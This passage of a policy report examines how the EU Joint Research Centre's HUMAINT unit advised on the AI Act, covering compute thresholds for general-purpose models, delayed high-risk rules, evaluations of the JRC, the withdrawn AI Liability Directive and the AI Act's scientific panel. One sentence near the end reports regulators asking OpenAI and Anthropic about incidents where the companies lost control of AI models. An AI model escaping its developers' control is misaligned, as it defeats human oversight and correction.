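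Even so, one of the reports draws on HUMAINT's early research. In it, Burden and colleagues asked how to tell from a model's abilities whether it is general-purpose. Their list of 14 cognitive abilities is partly based on a 2021 study by Tolan and colleagues, which was part of HUMAINT's work linking AI to the abilities that jobs require. Fernando Martínez-Plumed, one of the report's four authors, also appears in HUMAINT's 2021 brochure.

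The researchers reduced the 14 abilities to four domains: attention and search; comprehension and expression; learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. An evaluator would measure the model's level in each domain with questions graded by difficulty, combine the four levels into one score and compare it with a threshold. The choice of average can change the result. With a threshold of 3, a hypothetical model that scores 4, 4, 4 and 1 would count as general-purpose by its arithmetic mean (3.25) but not by its harmonic mean (about 2.3), which gives more weight to low scores. They left the choice of average and threshold to policymakers.

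In the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), the AI Office noted that the JRC was providing scientific evidence, but judged benchmarks "still too immature" to be reliable criteria. It instead proposed a threshold of 10²² floating-point operations, the basic calculations used in training. The Commission's final *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published that July, raise the threshold to 10²³ and also require that the model can generate language, or images or video from text.

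A common rule of thumb shows what the thresholds mean:

*training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens*

A language model with one billion parameters reaches 10²² operations after processing about 1.7 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), and 10²³ after about 17 trillion. The European Commission says it raised the threshold tenfold because it removed academic and non-profit research models from the examples it had used to set it.

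One of the JRC's reports proposes judging modified models by changes in their behaviour. The Commission's guidelines use training compute instead. A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes responsible for a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

The European Commission credits the JRC's expert pool with input to the guidelines, but their content suggests that the influence was limited, at least for the proposals based on capabilities and behaviour. Those proposals still have some relevance because the compute threshold is only indicative. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, however much compute went into it. The Commission also leaves open the use of benchmarks in future. The Act had already defined a general-purpose model, so the experts were advising on how to apply that definition,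 which affects which companies have to comply.

### The 2026 changes

The rules for high-risk uses in Annex III were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, largely because the standards were not ready. Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the revised dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. These dates were still subject to the final law, but the later one fits the year the European Parliament gives for the Act to take full effect. The EU also agreed to ban "nudification" apps, which create fake nude images of real people, according to an announcement linked in the European Commission's *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines for high risk AI systems*.

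The Commission also published its draft guidelines on high-risk classification late, on 19 May 2026 instead of 2 February, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026). The draft explains categories that Parliament and the Council had already settled, so any advice from HUMAINT on it would also help with applying the Act.

The review of prohibited and high-risk uses came out a day later and mentions no JRC research. The European Commission relied on discussions with member states, 547 responses to a public consultation, and 3,791 incidents from an OECD database. It found that the Act's bans may have a gap for AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent. It saw no immediate need to extend the ban on emotion recognition to areas such as migration, because it lacked evidence that the high-risk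 rules would be insufficient.

The Commission also wants more evidence on AI companions and mental support chatbots before it considers changing the high-risk list, which it must review every year. HUMAINT now studies conversational systems and AI's effects on mental health, according to the Joint Research Centre.

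## Outside views of the Joint Research Centre's advice and its limits

No known independent evaluation or audit covers HUMAINT alone. Outside experts who reviewed the JRC as a whole mostly praised it, while scholars have asked how freely a science service can advise the institution that employs it. The most direct judgment of the Commission's use of evidence comes from its own Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which initially rejected the impact assessment for the AI Act.

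### What evaluators of the JRC found

*Interim evaluation of the activities of the Joint Research Centre* (Heuer, Florea and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the JRC's work in 2021 and 2022. Rolf-Dieter Heuer, a former head of the particle physics laboratory CERN, chaired the group of nine outside experts. They found the JRC's work relevant and of high quality, with research at the frontier in many areas. The chapter on digital policy lists the AI Act among five laws that the JRC supported, but does not describe what the support changed. It discusses ECAT but not HUMAINT.

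The JRC's Director-General chose the panel for this evaluation in consultation with the JRC's Board of Governors, and the JRC provided the secretariat and most of the written evidence. The panel also interviewed three governors and eight people from other Commission departments and the Committee of the Regions, an EU advisory body. The evaluation is therefore better evidence that the JRC's users were satisfied than that its advice changed any law.

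Heuer and colleagues wrote that it "remains unclear who sets priorities" for the JRC's growing list of topics, and they wanted the JRC to communicate the gaps and uncertainties in its evidence more clearly. They also found the JRC almost invisible to national administrations. This low visibility could have limited HUMAINT's influence on the AI Act, because the member states negotiated changes to the proposal in the Council.

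Two earlier panels judged the JRC very differently. CORDIS's *JRC needs complete overhaul says independent panel* reports that a group under Etienne Davignon called for major reforms to the JRC's mission and organisation. Years later, a panel under Sir David King, a former chief scientific adviser to the British government, praised its "clear customer orientation", according to CORDIS's *Glowing report prompts new more strategic focus in JRC*. The JRC's main customers are the Commission's policy departments, so this praise does not show that the JRC is willing to contradict them.

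### Arguments for and against in-house science

The best argument for in-house science is that it gives researchers access to policymakers. Allegra (2026) writes in *The Evolution of Scientific Advice in EU Institutions* that the JRC's position gives it "privileged access to policymakers". HUMAINT's joint article with Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting of the AI Act proposal, is evidence of that access. But access does not guarantee that officials will use the research, as the few JRC citations in the impact assessment show.

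Allegra also suggests that embedded experts may understand policy processes and their constraints better than outsiders do. Any such advantage depends on continuity. HUMAINT has worked on AI since 2018, whereas the Commission's independent chief scientific advisers serve for three to five years and work only 20–40 days a year. Still, HUMAINT began as a three-year project, so its continuation was not guaranteed.

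The JRC's technical skill is well documented, at least for the organisation as a whole. But good research can fail to answer the question officials have to settle. For example, HUMAINT's award-winning study of young offenders could not help the Commission estimate costs.

The JRC also has no commercial clients, so it is largely free of business interests. Heuer and colleagues count its independence and neutrality among its advantages. Most of its money comes from EU research programmes. However, 15–20% of its annual budget of around €400 million, or €60–80 million, comes from tasks that other Commission departments request, so it is not free of their priorities.

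Allegra reports doubts about whether the JRC can give advice that challenges the Commission's positions, which is the main argument against in-house science. HUMAINT's 2022 article on facial processing shows that some disagreement is possible, since it questioned whether developers could meet the proposed requirement for error-free data. But a technical objection to one requirement is much less awkward for the Commission than a public case against the whole law.

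Moving the adviser outside the ordinary departments does not remove the problem. Anne Glover, the first chief scientific adviser to a Commission president, became involved in public disputes over pesticides and genetically modified organisms. The Commission distanced itself from her views, and in 2014 the next president decided not to renew the post.

Policy departments also help to set the JRC's research questions. They meet the JRC in groups before it plans its work programme, which Heuer and colleagues welcome because it keeps the research relevant. This arrangement could also discourage the JRC from studying questions that no department wants to ask. HUMAINT is a partial counterexample because it began at the Centre for Advanced Studies, which was open to research beyond ordinary policy support. An outside review published by the JRC had welcomed the new centre for bringing the JRC closer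 to universities.

Outsiders cannot check advice that they cannot read, such as the JRC's internal work on the rules for general-purpose AI. By contrast, the Commission's Scientific Advice Mechanism, which Allegra describes, usually produces a long review of the evidence by European academies and a shorter opinion by the chief scientific advisers, so readers can compare the recommendations with the research behind them. Because they cannot do this with the JRC's internal advice on the AI Act, the JRC's claim of an "instrumental role" is hard to confirm or refute.

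### The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's two opinions

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which is part of the Commission but not of the JRC, checks the quality of the Commission's draft impact assessments. The European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021) contains both of the Board's opinions on the AI Act.

The Board's first opinion, after a meeting on 16 December 2020, was negative. The draft did not make clear how the AI Act would fit with the planned rules on liability. It concentrated on the legal form of the options, with too little on their content and no explanation of why some were discarded. The Board also could not tell whether the costs would keep small companies out of the market.

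Some of the Board's detailed comments concern the risk categories, which the JRC says it influenced. The Board wanted a "firm justification" for the choice of four prohibited practices, a clear definition of high-risk systems, and reasons for the list of high-risk systems. It also asked how anyone could reliably identify high risks in systems that are complex, unpredictable and constantly adapting.

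Four months before the proposal, the Commission had risk categories but had not adequately explained them. If JRC research had provided their basis, the draft was the obvious place to present it. The inadequate explanation is only weak evidence against the JRC's claim, because the Board assessed the written justification and the drafters may have used research that they left out.

The Commission resubmitted the draft on 23 February 2021, and the second opinion was positive. The Board noted "substantial changes", including clearer options and a better explanation of how the Act would interact with other initiatives. Its one remaining reservation was that the draft did not justify its cost figures or give their sources. The Board asked the Commission to explain where and why the figures differed from the supporting study. The published version names the consultants' study as the source and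 explains why the Commission's own estimate is lower.

The Board's approval allowed the Commission to go ahead with the proposal. The Board judged the quality of the assessment but did not settle whether the categories had a sound scientific basis.

### Market and political explanations of the risk approach

Some scholars attribute the Act's design to the Commission's economic and political aims. In *The European Union's AI Act*, Smuha and Yeung begin their account in 2018, when policymakers feared that Europe was falling behind the United States and China, while the public was losing trust in technology companies. The Commission responded by promoting a distinctively European kind of AI, meant to help companies compete and reassure the public.

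In Smuha and Yeung's view, the White Paper had a "light-touch market-based orientation" that made fundamental rights a secondary concern. It treated AI systems much like toys, radio equipment and medical devices, whose makers must show that a product meets the rules before selling it. The 2021 proposal kept this model and imposed duties on the companies that supply AI and, to a lesser extent, on those that use it, but gave no rights to the people affected.

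In *European Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Niklas and Dencik argue that the goal of a single market shaped European technology policy from early on, and that even data protection law was partly a way to build that market. In 2018 the Commission wanted common legal solutions and standards for AI so that different national rules would not divide the market.

Smuha and Yeung's own account contains evidence that support for grading AI by risk was not confined to business. In June 2019 the HLEG, which Smuha coordinated and Yeung belonged to, recommended "a risk-based approach to AI policy-making" that would consider harm to society as well as to individuals, and called for precaution where risks were unacceptable. About half of the group came from industry, and the rest came from universities and civil society.

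The Commission argued that strict rules for every AI system would be disproportionate. This argument is partly economic, but it is also a reason to focus protection on the people most likely to suffer harm. Market aims convincingly explain why the Act resembles product safety law. They explain less well why a particular use is on the high-risk list, because any list would unify the market if it applied everywhere. Research could have influenced the choice of uses, although Smuha and Yeung's history of the Act does not mention the JRC.

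### The AI Liability Directive

The JRC also says it contributed to the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed on 28 September 2022 and later withdrew. The directive was for people harmed despite the AI Act's safeguards. Under ordinary fault-based rules, a victim has to prove that someone was at fault and that the fault caused the damage. The Commission argued in its *AI Liability Directive* (2022) that the complexity and opacity of AI could make this proof too difficult or expensive.

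The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* describes two remedies. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems, and a "presumption of causality" would have made it easier to link a fault to the damage. The defendant could have rebutted the presumption.

Suppose a delivery drone hits a cyclist after its operator ignored a required safety procedure. Under the ordinary rules, the cyclist would have to prove that ignoring the procedure caused the drone's mistake. Under the proposal, the court would presume this causal link if the cyclist met certain conditions, and the operator would have to disprove it.

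AI Watch gives one example of the JRC's contribution, *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022). The paper is about the burden of proof and covers cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in education. Two of its five authors, Charisi and Gómez, also wrote HUMAINT's 2021 brochure, and two others worked at a different JRC site, so the paper is joint work with HUMAINT authors.

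The researchers identified four features of some AI systems that make causes hard to prove: they rely on statistical patterns rather than causal relationships, their workings are opaque, their behaviour is unpredictable, and they may continue to learn during use. Even if the defendant handed over the documentation, training data and logs, an expert could struggle to prove a fault or defect. The researchers concluded that the law should ease the burden of proof on victims. Their analysis particularly supports a presumption in the victim's favour, because access to evidence might not be enough.

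The paper appeared in November 2022, two months after the proposal, but the researchers may have shared their examples earlier. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) mentions delivery robots and drones, and has one annex on vacuum cleaners and another on case scenarios. The report's examples are similar to the paper's, so it is plausible that the researchers contributed to them.

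Fernández Llorca and colleagues acknowledge that a Commission expert group had already identified their main idea, the difficulty of proof, in 2019. Parliament went further in 2020 and asked for strict liability for operators of high-risk systems, which would have spared victims from proving fault. The Commission chose rebuttable presumptions as the "least interventionist tool", partly to avoid discouraging innovation. That was a political judgment about how to divide the risk between victims and companies, which the JRC's paper could not settle.

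In February 2025 the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. That May, Parliament's internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary. The Commission formally withdrew it in October, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

Explanations for the withdrawal vary. IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, argued that the directive would have led to fragmented national rules. The Commission had proposed it partly to prevent such fragmentation. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the announcement followed criticism of EU regulation by the American vice-president, JD Vance,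 but that the proposal's prospects were already poor. Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive* points out that the revised Product Liability Directive, which the Commission had proposed at the same time, became law in October 2024.

None of these explanations contradicts the JRC researchers' technical findings. But the Commission had conceded in its impact assessment that the problem had not yet arisen in any court case. The researchers could show how a victim might fail to prove a claim, but not how often this would happen. Even with much stronger evidence, the Commission would still have needed Parliament and the member states to agree. The JRC may well have contributed to the proposal, as it says, but the proposal did not become law.

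### Comparison with the AI Act's scientific panel

The AI Act created another source of advice, a scientific panel of independent experts. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of 60 members for two-year terms after an open call. More than 1,000 people had applied, according to the University of Hamburg (2026), whose professor Judith Simon is on the panel. JRC researchers are Commission staff, whereas panel members serve in a personal capacity. The Commission still selects them, but the rules limit its choice. For example, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* says that no country may have more than three members.

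The panel advises the AI Office and national authorities on general-purpose AI. It can also issue "qualified alerts" about systemic risks, a formal power that JRC researchers lack. The panel has already taken part in enforcement. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, from November 2026, reports that members contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which the companies had lost control of AI models.

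The AI Office helps set the panel's agenda. At the November meeting, it presented the priorities on which it needed scientific input, and members could suggest other topics to discuss with it. The panel is independent, but not all its advice is public. The Commission's report of the meeting summarises the questions to the companies and lists the risks that members discussed, but gives no individual opinions or recommendations. The JRC publishes many signed studies, so outsiders can sometimes examine its reasoning more closely than the panel's.
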